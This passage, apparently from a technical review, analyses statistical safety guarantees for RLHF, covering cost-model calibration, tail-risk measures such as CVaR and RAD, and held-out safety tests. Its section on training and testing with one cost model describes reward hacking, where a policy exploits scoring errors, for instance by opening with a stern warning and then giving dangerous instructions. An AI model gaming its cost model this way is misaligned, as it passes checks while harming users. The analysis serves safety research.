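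The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. If a cost model adds 10 on a random half of the prompts and subtracts 10 on the rest, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises from 5 to 11.2. The test margin rises from 0.10 to 0.23, and HC-RLHF's training limit, with K = 0.97, tightens by 10.8 points instead of 4.8. A real network is unlikely to produce shifts this large, but the loss wouldn't penalise such shifts.

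The level of harm that a cost of 0 represents depends on how training starts and how the network generalises. If each response's cost were a separate number that started at 0, each comparison would raise one cost and lower the other by the same amount, so the costs would stay centred on 0 however harmful the responses were. For a question about baking bread, the slightly worse of two harmless answers might get a cost of 1. For a question about poisons, the milder of two dangerous answers might get −1. A cost of 0 would then mean "about as harmful as the responses that annotators compared for this prompt". Real networks probably do better because they use the same weights for all prompts. For example, refusals of different dangerous questions look much alike, so they are likely to get similar costs.

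Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless count responses with a cost above 0 as harmful and require τ to be 0 or lower. They found that 97 to 99 per cent of HC-RLHF's responses had costs below 0, which may partly mean that those responses were milder than the typical response in the training data.

One could reply that the zero is only a convention, since adding 3 to every cost is the same as lowering τ by 3. A user could have people label a few hundred responses, find the cost at which responses become harmful, and choose τ accordingly. The guarantee would hold for that τ, provided the user fixed it before the test. This reply works well for a constant shift but less well for one that varies between prompts, because a cost of −2 might then be harmless for one question and dangerous for another, and no single threshold would suit both.

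### Safe RLHF's harm labels

Safe RLHF fixes the zero with the safe and unsafe labels that annotators give to individual responses. Dai and colleagues add two terms to the loss for each comparison:

−log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂))

The sign s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Each label counts as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one exactly on the boundary of harm, whose cost is 0. The cost should therefore be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

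With these terms, adding 3 to every cost now changes the loss. If a harmless response has a cost of −2 and a harmful one has a cost of 2, their label terms add up to 0.25. After the shift, the costs are 1 and 5 and the total is 1.32, nearly all of it from the harmless response, because its cost now has the wrong sign.

Safe RLHF trained its cost models with safety labels. On held-out data, the sign of the cost matched the label 95.6 per cent of the time in the first round and about 85 per cent in the next two. The later two models ranked pairs of responses correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

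Chittepu and colleagues left out the label terms, which they say artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. But the safety test needs the information that the labels provide, because it compares an average with a fixed number. Their description would fit if the only aim were to rank responses.

### Whether comparisons can outweigh the labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's labels are too weak. Annotators have to rank even two harmless responses against each other, so the loss always pushes up the cost of one of them. K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, and the paper concludes that the comparisons can push a harmless response's cost above 0.

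Its toy example has two responses that annotators label harmless. The milder one has a fixed cost of −0.9. The other has a cost C, and annotators judge it the more harmful of the two in N comparisons. The best value of C balances the upward push from N comparisons against the downward push from K labels:

K · σ(C) = N / (1 + exp(C + 0.9))

At C = 0.1, this requires about twice as many comparisons as labels. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, so the harmless response gets a cost of about 0.1, which is on the harmful side.

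The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't match Safe RLHF's published loss, which attaches a label term to both responses in every comparison. If a response appears in ten comparisons, its label counts ten times. The two pushes then have equal weight:

σ(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(C + 0.9))

The solution is C = −0.45, halfway between the milder response's cost and 0. More generally, at C = 0, the label pushes the cost down with a force of 0.5, and a comparison with a response whose cost is below 0 pushes it up with a force of less than 0.5. Such comparisons can therefore raise a harmless response's cost toward 0 but not above it, at least when each cost can vary freely. The objection would apply to a loss that used each label only once, where comparisons with two milder responses at −0.9 would be enough to raise the cost to about 0.12.

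The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its toy example. The researchers classified 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model using both that method's cost model and their own. Human experts then checked the responses classified as safe by each cost model.

| Cost model | Responses called safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 786 | 714 | 72 |

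Safe RLHF's cost model must have flagged as unsafe at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. In a separate set of examples, a response received a cost of 0.80, apparently because of its vocabulary, even though it said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. These results are hard to reconcile with the 85 per cent accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. However, the prompts were different, and a cost threshold of zero that suits one set of prompts may not suit another. The evidence also comes from the developers of a competing method.

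Their alternative uses no comparisons. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, plus a new output layer, on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. The cost is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a response is unsafe. Because this range is known, a safety test can use Hoeffding's bound without clipping the costs. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the bound's margin is 0.017.

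This kind of cost model also has drawbacks. The labels don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, as the paper acknowledges, and 2,500 examples cover only a small part of what users might ask. Dai and colleagues had already used a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found it much less effective at making the policy harmless than their combination of comparisons and labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports better results with a different classifier, but it also changed the training objective, so the cost model doesn't account for all of the policy's gains.

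The false alarms in the table make a policy more cautious than necessary, but they don't let harm through. Missed harm is more serious for a guarantee, and the two cost models did about equally well at avoiding it. Experts disagreed with roughly 9 per cent of each model's "safe" verdicts.

### Costs that understate severe harm

A cost model needs to get the size of large costs right as well as the zero point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studied this problem in simulated robots, where the simulator records the true cost. Those costs tend to have a heavy right tail, so a few runs are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit another soon afterwards. The paper found that cost models trained on comparisons spread costs more symmetrically, which makes the average too low.

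They trained policies with Safe RLHF's kind of cost model and then looked up the true costs. The table shows the three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Policy trained on true costs | Policy trained on learned costs | With the researchers' correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The policies met their limits when measured by the learned costs, but their true costs were 20 to 35 per cent above those limits. The gaps were much smaller on three easier tasks, which limited a robot's speed.

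The correction, called a dead zone, requires the cost of an unsafe run to be above a positive number instead of above 0. This stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. A value of 1 worked well, while 2 made the policies too cautious. Lowering the limit for the ordinary cost model also reduced true costs, but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. A developer who cannot see the true costs also wouldn't know how far to lower the limit.

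The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, because the method assumes preference labels without noise. Such labels show which of two runs is worse, but not by how much. Human annotators sometimes disagree, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the rate of disagreement to estimate the gap. This works only for small gaps, because disagreement over large ones is too rare to measure in any real dataset. At a gap of 10, annotators should mistake the milder response for the more harmful one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 20, about once in 485 million.

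A cap on the cost model's scores can change whether a policy is judged to meet the constraint. If 99 per cent of a policy's responses have a true cost of −1 and the rest have a true cost of 200, the average true cost is about 1. If the model's scores matched the true costs but were capped at 10, the average score would be about −0.9.

The researchers also tried the dead zone on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In comparisons scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the dead-zone method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF. They call this experiment preliminary. It had no record of true harm, so it could not show whether the learned costs were too low.

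### Training and testing with the same cost model

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to train the policy and to test it. Training shifts the policy towards responses that get a low cost. These are often less harmful, but they can also be harmful responses that the cost model scores wrongly. When the policy learns to produce these wrongly scored responses, it is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of RLHF, because RLHF relies on learned reward models.

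Suppose a cost model gives −6 to any response that opens with a stern warning, even if dangerous instructions follow, when the cost should be 8. After training, 30 per cent of the policy's responses have this form, and the others have a correct cost of −3. The two averages are

measured: 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−6) = −3.9

true: 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 8 = 0.3

The policy exceeds the cost limit of 0, but it passes the test easily. It would also pass with 4 million new prompts, because the cost model would make the same mistake on them. Testing on new prompts can show that a policy has memorised its training prompts, but not that it has learned to exploit the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* quotes a real response with this structure. A Safe RLHF model, asked about laundering money, called it highly illegal and advised against it, then began to describe how to do it.

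A cost model that is accurate before training can become inaccurate afterwards, because the policy starts to produce different responses. Let e be the cost model's typical error (the root mean square) on responses from the reference model. A standard inequality then limits the error in the trained policy's average cost to

e · √( E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

where the average is over the trained policy's responses. If e is 1 and those responses are on average 16 times as likely as under the reference model, the average cost could be wrong by up to 4 points, or 40 test margins. For long responses the ratio can reach the millions, and the bound becomes useless. The KL penalty in RLHF helps by discouraging such drift, but nobody sets its weight to achieve a particular bound on this error.

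*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a similar effect when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the best score. Generating more responses would always help if the reward and cost models were perfect, but when the models are imperfect, it also makes the best score more likely to result from a scoring error. More responses therefore may not bring the result closer to the best possible.

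Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by refitting the cost model in each of their three rounds, using new human judgements of the current policy's responses. If a policy learned to exploit an error in the cost model in one round, annotators could correct the error in the next. HC-RLHF's test does not include refitting, and even with refitting, the final policy can still exploit errors in the last cost model.

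### A separate judge

One fix is to train the policy against one cost model and test it with another. The developer can split the annotated prompts in two and fit a model to each half. The proof of the guarantee still holds when the second model's costs replace the first's. A policy that has exploited a quirk of the first model will probably get a higher cost from the second.

The two models still share some errors. If annotators tend to miss dangerous advice in technical language, both models will learn to miss it. Using different base models and different annotators would help. Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate than one trained on all of it. Dai and colleagues used a partial version of this approach. They fit separate reward and cost models to data from all three rounds and used those models only for evaluation.

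Chittepu and colleagues used another language model as a judge only to compare finished models. The safety test didn't use its judgments, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer can also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts and include the judge's error rate in the bound. This is simplest when the limit is on the share of harmful responses. Let a be an upper confidence bound on the share of responses that the judge flags, and b an upper confidence bound on the share of harmful responses among those it doesn't flag. Even if every flagged response is harmful, the true share of harmful responses is at most

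a + (1 − a) · b

If each bound can fail with probability δ/2, the combined bound fails with probability at most δ.

The human checks in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* provide realistic numbers. Its cost model flagged 102 of 1,000 responses from the paper's own policy. Experts read the other 898 and found 56 of them unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Evidence | Upper bound on the share of harmful responses |
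|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts alone | 11.5% |
| The judge plus human checks of 200 unflagged responses, 12 of them harmful | 20.3% |
| The judge plus human checks of all 898 unflagged responses | 17.4% |

The middle row assumes that a smaller check would have found about the same error rate. With a limit of 15 per cent, the policy would pass if the judge's labels were taken as correct, but fail once the bound includes the judge's errors. The corrected bounds are somewhat pessimistic, because some flagged responses are probably harmless. The developer could tighten the bounds by having people check a sample of the flagged responses too.

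Prediction-powered inference, the technique behind the 2024 paper on semi-supervised risk control mentioned earlier, instead uses human labels to correct the judge's average. The developer takes the judge's average score on a large sample and adds the average difference, human score minus judge score, on a smaller one. Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of 4,000 responses. On 400 others, it misses 12 harmful responses and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones, so the correction is (12 − 4)/400, or 2 percentage points. The estimate is 7 per cent, and with δ = 0.1 the upper confidence bound is about 8.4 per cent.

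The judge improves the bound only slightly here. With 28 harmful responses among the 400, the human labels alone would give a bound of about 8.6 per cent. Roughly, the judge reduces the margin only if its labels differ from the human labels less often than responses are harmful. If only 1 per cent of responses are harmful and the labels differ on 4 per cent, the correction adds more noise than the judge removes, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. A guarantee for a very safe policy therefore needs either an extremely accurate judge or more human labels.

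Human labels can also be wrong. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another on only about two thirds of safety rankings. Averaging several people's labels reduces random mistakes but does not help with harm that most of them would overlook.

### Uncertainty about the cost model

Alternatively, the developer can take all the cost models that fit the comparisons about as well as the best one, compute the policy's average cost under each, and use the highest average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the equivalent for rewards, pessimistic estimation, which chooses a policy by its lowest plausible value.

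For one such method, which assumes the Bradley–Terry formula and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, the survey gives a high-probability bound on how far the chosen policy falls short. The bound is proportional to

e^(2HR) · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, H is the number of steps in each interaction and R is the largest possible reward. The exponential factor arises because, as described above, annotators nearly always agree when gaps are large, so each comparison carries little information. For a single response (H = 1) with rewards up to 5, the factor is about 22,000. Later work in the survey replaces the weighted sum with much more general reward functions, but a neural network with billions of weights leaves a great many plausible models to consider.

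This approach also has a problem with HC-RLHF's costs, because comparisons don't determine the zero point. Adding 1,000 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so the highest plausible average has no upper limit. The developer has to use labels to set the zero point or limit the difference in cost between two policies instead of an absolute cost.

A substitute that needs fewer resources is to train perhaps five cost models from different random starts and use the highest of their average cost estimates. This can catch errors that vary from one model to the next. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate is at least as high as the true cost, since all five models may make the same mistake.

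### POSTPI and comparison with an initial policy

POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), the method of Tse and colleagues, uses only preferences. It guarantees that the chance of returning a policy worse than the user's initial one is at most δ, where "worse" is measured by the true reward instead of a learned score. Its two stages, policy optimization and a safety test, match HC-RLHF's.

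*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes an older algorithm with a similar guarantee for cases where the rewards are known. The user picks a minimum level of performance and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. That minimum is an absolute number, which preferences alone cannot determine. Comparing against the initial policy removes the need for one. Adding a prompt-dependent term h(x) to every reward changes both policies' averages by the same amount, because both face the same prompts, so the difference between them stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so the units don't matter either.

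Average reward is still hard to infer from preferences, and counting how often people prefer the new policy's response is not enough. Suppose the new policy's reward is 1 point higher than the old policy's on 90 per cent of prompts and 20 points lower on the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the new policy about 66 per cent of the time, but its average reward would be 1.1 points lower. Any guarantee about the true average therefore needs an assumption about how preferences depend on the sizes of the rewards, not just on which is higher.

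Tse and colleagues support POSTPI's guarantee with a proof and experiments in Safety Gymnasium, where they report that the guarantee held reliably. They say that conventional RLHF has an unacceptably high chance of returning a poor policy. Language models have no true reward to check against, so the assumed link between preferences and reward could fail without anyone noticing.

To adapt POSTPI's guarantee to safety, a developer would replace "reward no lower" with "cost no higher". They would also need preference data that covers the new policy's responses, which may differ considerably from those in the original dataset, and a test that accounts for every plausible cost function but that some policy can still pass. Nobody has shown how to do this for a large network.

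A developer who is content to limit the share of harmful responses can measure it more directly with human labels. The old and new policies answer the same 1,000 fresh prompts, and people label all 2,000 responses without knowing which policy wrote them. Suppose that on 20 prompts only the new policy's response is harmful, and on 50 prompts only the old policy's is. The new policy's share of harmful responses is then 3 percentage points lower, with a margin of about 1.1 points at δ = 0.1. The upper confidence bound on the change is −1.9 points, so the new policy passes.

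This test doesn't need a cost model, a zero point or the Bradley–Terry formula, but it depends on people recognising harmful responses. It still only guarantees safety relative to the starting model, so if a developer started from Alpaca-7B, a new model that gave harmful responses to half of the evaluation prompts would count as an improvement.

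## Average cost and rare severe harm

Even with a perfect cost model and a valid upper confidence bound, HC-RLHF would limit only the average cost. Suppose every response from one model has a cost of −1. A second model's responses cost −1.5 in 99 per cent of cases and 48.5 in the other 1 per cent, so its average is the same:

0.99 × (−1.5) + 0.01 × 48.5 = −1

With τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the upper confidence bound is −1 for the first model and about −0.9 for the second, so both pass. The sample includes about 40 severe responses, but the second model still passes because its true average cost is below the limit. HC-RLHF's training would discourage such a model, because the tightened constraint penalises a high standard deviation, but the guarantee comes from the test.

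The harmful responses need not be rare. If costs range from −20 to 20, a policy with an average cost of 0 could have a cost of 10 on two thirds of its responses and −20 on the rest.

### Why the limit is on an average

Safe RLHF limits the average cost because training has no practical way to enforce a limit on every response. Du and colleagues give the same reason for using an average. Testing has a similar problem, because no finite sample can show that something never happens.

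An average cost is much easier to work with than a measure of the worst responses, because every sampled response helps to estimate the average. Of the 1,024 costs that HC-RLHF stores during training, only about 10 come from the worst 1 per cent of responses.

The average can also be the right measure if cost represents harm in units that add up, such as money lost. For a service that gives a million responses a day, total daily harm would then be roughly a million times the average, so minimising the average would minimise the total. Severe harm would already count for more because its cost is higher.

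This defence doesn't fit learned cost models well. Their scores predict which response annotators will call more harmful, so a response with a cost of 40 is not necessarily four times as harmful as one with a cost of 10. Costs can also be negative, so in the second model 99 slightly milder responses offset each severe one in the average without reducing the harm it does.

Replacing each cost c with max(c, 0) is a simple way to keep negative costs from offsetting positive ones. The first model's average cost is then 0 and the second's is 0.485. With a threshold of 0.1, the first model would pass the same safety test and the second would fail.

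### Three limits on the tail

A user who cares about rare severe harm can limit the share of responses above some harm level h:

Pr(c(x, y) > h) ≤ p

Here p is the share of responses that the user allows to be harmful, and δ is still the chance of returning a policy that exceeds the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano also use one probability for a single bad outcome and another for errors in estimating the cost.

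The share limit can also be written as Q(1 − p) ≤ h, where the quantile Q(q) is the lowest value such that at least a fraction q of responses have a cost at or below it. This limit does not account for how far the worst responses exceed h. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, warn that quantiles often underestimate tail risk for this reason.

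Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction p of responses:

CVaR_p = (1/p) · ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = 1 − p to 1

A limit on CVaR is stricter than the same limit on the average or on the quantile Q(1 − p), because CVaR is never lower than either. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent measure for rewards, the average of the lowest ones, and notes that Chaudhary and colleagues had already built it into the RLHF objective in 2024. That paper defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile, which can give a different answer when many outcomes are tied. Every response from the second model costs at least Q(0.99) = −1.5, so this definition would average all of them and give −1, which would again hide the severe responses.

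First-order stochastic dominance compares the policy with a reference model at every cost level. The new policy is safer in this sense if, for every t,

Pr(C_π > t) ≤ Pr(C_ref > t)

where C_π and C_ref are the costs of the two models' responses. Equivalently, Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q. A policy that meets this condition is at least as good as the reference on the average, on every quantile and on CVaR for every p. But many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, and a harmful reference model makes the condition easy to meet.

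| Measure | Always −1 | 48.5 in 1% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | −1 |
| Share above 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 99% quantile | −1 | −1.5 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −1 | 8.5 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −1 | 48.5 |

The second model looks safer than the first when judged by the 99 per cent quantile. Neither model dominates the other, because the second is better at most quantile levels but far worse at the highest ones.

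### Certifying that harm is rare

For a share limit, the exact binomial bound gives the number of test prompts a developer needs. With no harmful responses in the sample, the candidate passes if

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.3 / p for δ = 0.1

| Highest acceptable share | Prompts with no harmful response | Prompts with one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | about 3,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | about 39,000 |
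| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million | about 3.9 million |

If harm means a cost above 0, the models that Chittepu and colleagues trained with HC-RLHF would fail even the first of these limits, because a sample of 2,302 responses would contain at least about 20 harmful ones.

A candidate also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With 2,302 prompts and a limit of 1 in 1,000, a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 2,000 prompts passes only 32 per cent of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 79 per cent of the time, and a model needs a rate of about 1 in 22,000 to pass 90 per cent of the time.

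At a limit of 1 in a million, a service that gives a million responses a day would still produce about one harmful response daily, so the limit is not too strict for a large service. But checking 2.3 million responses at one minute each would take a person about 19 years of full-time work. An automatic judge could check them quickly, but its mistakes could easily outnumber the harmful responses.

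Concentrating the test on a risky category reduces the number of prompts needed. If harm occurs only in a category that makes up 1 per cent of traffic, an overall limit of 1 in a million allows a rate of 1 in 10,000 within the category, which takes 23,025 prompts to test. This assumes that the other 99 per cent of traffic is harmless, which the test doesn't check.

### RAD

RAD, or Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, trains a policy against the reference model's whole cost distribution. It replaces the limit on average cost with

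∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, from q = 0 to 1

At each level q, the integrand is how far the new policy's quantile is below the reference model's. The experiments used κ = 10.

This constraint doesn't require dominance, despite the method's name. It adds up the improvements and leaves out every level at which the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference model's responses always have a cost of 0, and the new policy's have a cost of −12 in 99 per cent of cases and 48.5 in the rest. The integral is 0.99 × 12 ≈ 11.9, so the new policy satisfies the constraint, although its worst responses are much more harmful than any from the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed measure "does not by itself certify" dominance.

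A user can make RAD pay more attention to the tail by multiplying the gap at each level by a weight w(q). This connects it to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

ρ_w = ∫ Q(q) · w(q) dq

The weights add up to 1 and never decrease as q rises, so worse responses count at least as much as better ones. The average and CVaR are both special cases. The table applies the settings from the RAD experiments to the model that has a cost of 48.5 in 1 per cent of responses.

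| Weighting | w(q) | Weight on the worst 1% | Risk of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the average) | 1 | 1% | −1 |
| Linear | 2q | 2% | −0.5 |
| Power | 3q² | 3% | −0.01 |
| Exponential | 3e^(3q) / (e³ − 1) | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10% | 3.5 |

The smooth weightings are only mildly sensitive to rare harm. With a limit of 0, the power weighting would still accept this model.

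Let G be the weighted total of the levels where the new policy is better, and R the weighted total of those where it is worse. Then

ρ_w(new policy) = ρ_w(reference) − G + R

RAD requires G ≥ κ, so it guarantees an improvement of κ only if R is 0. In the example with −12 and 48.5, weighting the worst 10 per cent gives G = 10.8 and R = 4.85. The constraint holds, but CVaR falls by 5.95 instead of 10. Chittepu and colleagues say that R typically approaches 0 as training converges, but their results tables give only G − R, which is not enough to confirm this. Requiring R to be 0 would enforce dominance more directly, at least at the levels with positive weight.

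### How RAD trains a policy

Training generates responses, scores them with the cost model and sorts the costs to estimate a set of quantiles q₁ to q_N. It then measures the gap between these and the reference model's quantiles by solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move one distribution onto the other with the smallest total penalty. In this version, only moving a cost upwards adds to the penalty. A small entropy term makes the solution change smoothly with the quantiles, so that training can compute a gradient. Sinkhorn iteration, a fast procedure, finds the solution.

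Each response then gets an augmented reward:

R(x, y) = r̃ + λ · Σ gᵢ · 1[c(x, y) ≤ qᵢ]

Here r̃ is the reward after the penalty for drifting, and gᵢ is the rate at which the constraint's left side grows as qᵢ falls. The bracket is 1 if the response's cost is at or below qᵢ and 0 otherwise, so a mild response gets many bonuses and a very harmful one gets none. As in HC-RLHF, training updates the policy with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and λ with dual ascent.

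One approximation weakens this reward for the most severe harm. The exact gradient of a quantile includes division by the density of costs at that quantile, but RAD omits this step because the density is unknown. Extreme costs are rare, so their density is low, and dividing by it would give the top quantiles much more weight. If a policy is better than the reference at every level and the weights are uniform, the exact formula amounts to an ordinary penalty on cost, whereas RAD penalises a response's rank. Two responses above the highest quantile therefore get the same bonus of zero, even if one has a cost of 50 and the other 500.

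### RAD against Safe RLHF

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds for each of seven weightings. They set Safe RLHF's threshold to −10 to match κ = 10, because the reference model's average cost was about 0. On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 55 per cent of the reference model's.

They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The last two columns show how often RAD won and lost against Safe RLHF, with standard deviations across seeds.

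| RAD weighting | Safe by the cost model | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| 90% quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
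| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce a higher share of safe responses than the baselines, but the uniform and 90 per cent quantile versions fell below Safe RLHF on average. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions have the clearest leads. The CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the spread between seeds.

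The CVaR version shows that a policy can trade a higher average cost for a safer tail. Compared with the reference model, it reduced average cost by about 91 per cent as much as Safe RLHF did, but it reduced the average cost of the worst 10 per cent by about 1.7 times as much. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF, as did the linear and 90 per cent quantile versions. The other four versions were about level with Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

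Safe RLHF used a different optimiser from RAD, which could explain part of any gap between them. The uniform version of RAD controls for this because it keeps RAD's optimiser but doesn't favour the tail. It did no better than Safe RLHF, so the other versions' gains probably come from their weights, though with three seeds this conclusion is tentative. HarmBench results also didn't always improve with tail weight, since CVaR puts the most weight on the worst 1 per cent but did less well than the power and exponential weightings.

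RAD has no held-out safety test and no failure probability. It estimates quantiles from training samples and treats them as exact, much as Safe RLHF does with the average cost. The experiments don't include HC-RLHF, so they can't show whether it produces fewer severe responses than RAD.

### Adding a held-out test to a tail limit

A developer could test a RAD policy as HC-RLHF does, with a frozen candidate and fresh prompts, but with an upper confidence bound on CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues derive one from a normal approximation. Its margin is

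z · s_p / (p · √m)

where z is 1.28 for δ = 0.1. To get s_p, the developer raises every cost below the sample's Q(1 − p) to that value and takes the standard deviation. Dividing by p makes the margin larger, because only a fraction p of the sample is in the tail.

The same paper considers bounds that need no normal approximation. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error in the whole distribution at once. It moves each quantile up by

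ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

and assigns the maximum possible cost to the top fraction ε of responses. With 4,000 prompts, ε is 1.9 per cent, so the bound for the worst 1 per cent is simply the maximum cost, whatever the sample contains. A related bound based on the Berk–Jones statistic is tighter in the tail. Both hold for every weighting at the same time, so a user could even choose the weights after seeing the costs.

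Another option is to turn CVaR into an ordinary average. For any number η,

CVaR_p ≤ η + E[max(c − η, 0)] / p

with equality when η is the quantile Q(1 − p). The developer can choose η from the training costs and then apply the empirical Bernstein or betting bound to max(c − η, 0) on the test prompts. A poor choice of η makes the test stricter, but the guarantee still holds.

The table compares the margins for 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, assuming that η is well chosen and that costs are roughly normal, with an average of −5, a standard deviation of 5 and a range from −20 to 20.

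| Quantity | True value | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 3.8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 8.3 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 11.7 |

Reducing the margin for the worst 1 per cent to 0.5 would take about 3,500 prompts with the normal approximation, 42,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound and 11 million with DKW. The first figure is optimistic because only about 35 of the 3,500 responses would be in the tail, and a normal approximation is least reliable for rare, extreme costs. A dependable test of the worst 1 per cent would therefore need tens of thousands of prompts, about ten times as many as in HC-RLHF's test set. This is feasible when a cost model scores the responses.

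Chen, Shen and colleagues used their bounds to choose a cutoff on an automatic toxicity score, so that the system gives only responses that score below the cutoff and otherwise declines to answer. They took 10,000 prompts and responses from Llama 2 7B, chose the cutoff on 60 per cent of the prompts and checked it on the rest. All three bounds kept CVaR within the target, and the normal approximation needed the fewest drafts per response. The smallest tail they tried was the worst 10 per cent. They used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, so the experiment tests the statistics but not the agreement with real people.

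Dominance is harder to test than CVaR. With 4,000 responses from each model, two DKW bounds leave an uncertainty of 3.9 percentage points in the comparison at every cost level. For costs that both models almost never exceed, the test could show only that the new policy exceeds them at most 3.9 points more often than the other model. No test on a finite sample can certify exact dominance if the new policy might produce a catastrophic response that the sample missed.

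### How many responses before an unsafe one

All of these measures pool the prompts, so a policy can pass even if a few prompts nearly always lead to harm. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead ask how many responses a model can give to one particular prompt before the first unsafe one. They call this number T, and their method predicts a lower bound L(x) for each prompt x such that

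Pr(T ≥ L(x)) ≥ 90 per cent

over new prompts. If each response to a prompt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the best possible bound for that prompt is 106.

The difficulty is that T can be enormous, and a developer can afford only a limited number of responses per prompt. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have died, and the method borrows from their survival analysis:

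1. Train a network to predict quantiles of T from the prompt.
2. For each calibration prompt, decide at random whether to sample it. If so, generate up to the predicted number of responses.
3. Weight each sampled prompt by 1 divided by its chance of selection, and estimate how often an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound.
4. Choose the least cautious prediction for which this estimate stays at or below 10 per cent.

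Each prompt's chance of being sampled is set to make the best use of a fixed budget. Unless it reaches 100 per cent, this chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses the prompt requires. A prompt that needs 100 times as many responses as another is therefore a tenth as likely to be sampled.

The formal guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, is for 90 per cent minus an allowance. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 2.8 percentage points if every weight is 1, and 15 points if weights can reach 10. Weights become large when the budget is small compared with the longest run of responses the developer wants to predict.

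Davidov and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 1B, about 30 million responses and a toxicity classifier as the judge. Coverage stayed close to 90 per cent at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher and therefore more informative bounds. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

A developer could use L(x) to send risky prompts to a stricter filter or to limit how often a user can regenerate an answer. Computing L(x) then takes only one run of the prediction network. The guarantee still holds if each response depends on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps adjusting the request, provided the calibration data came from the same kind of interaction.

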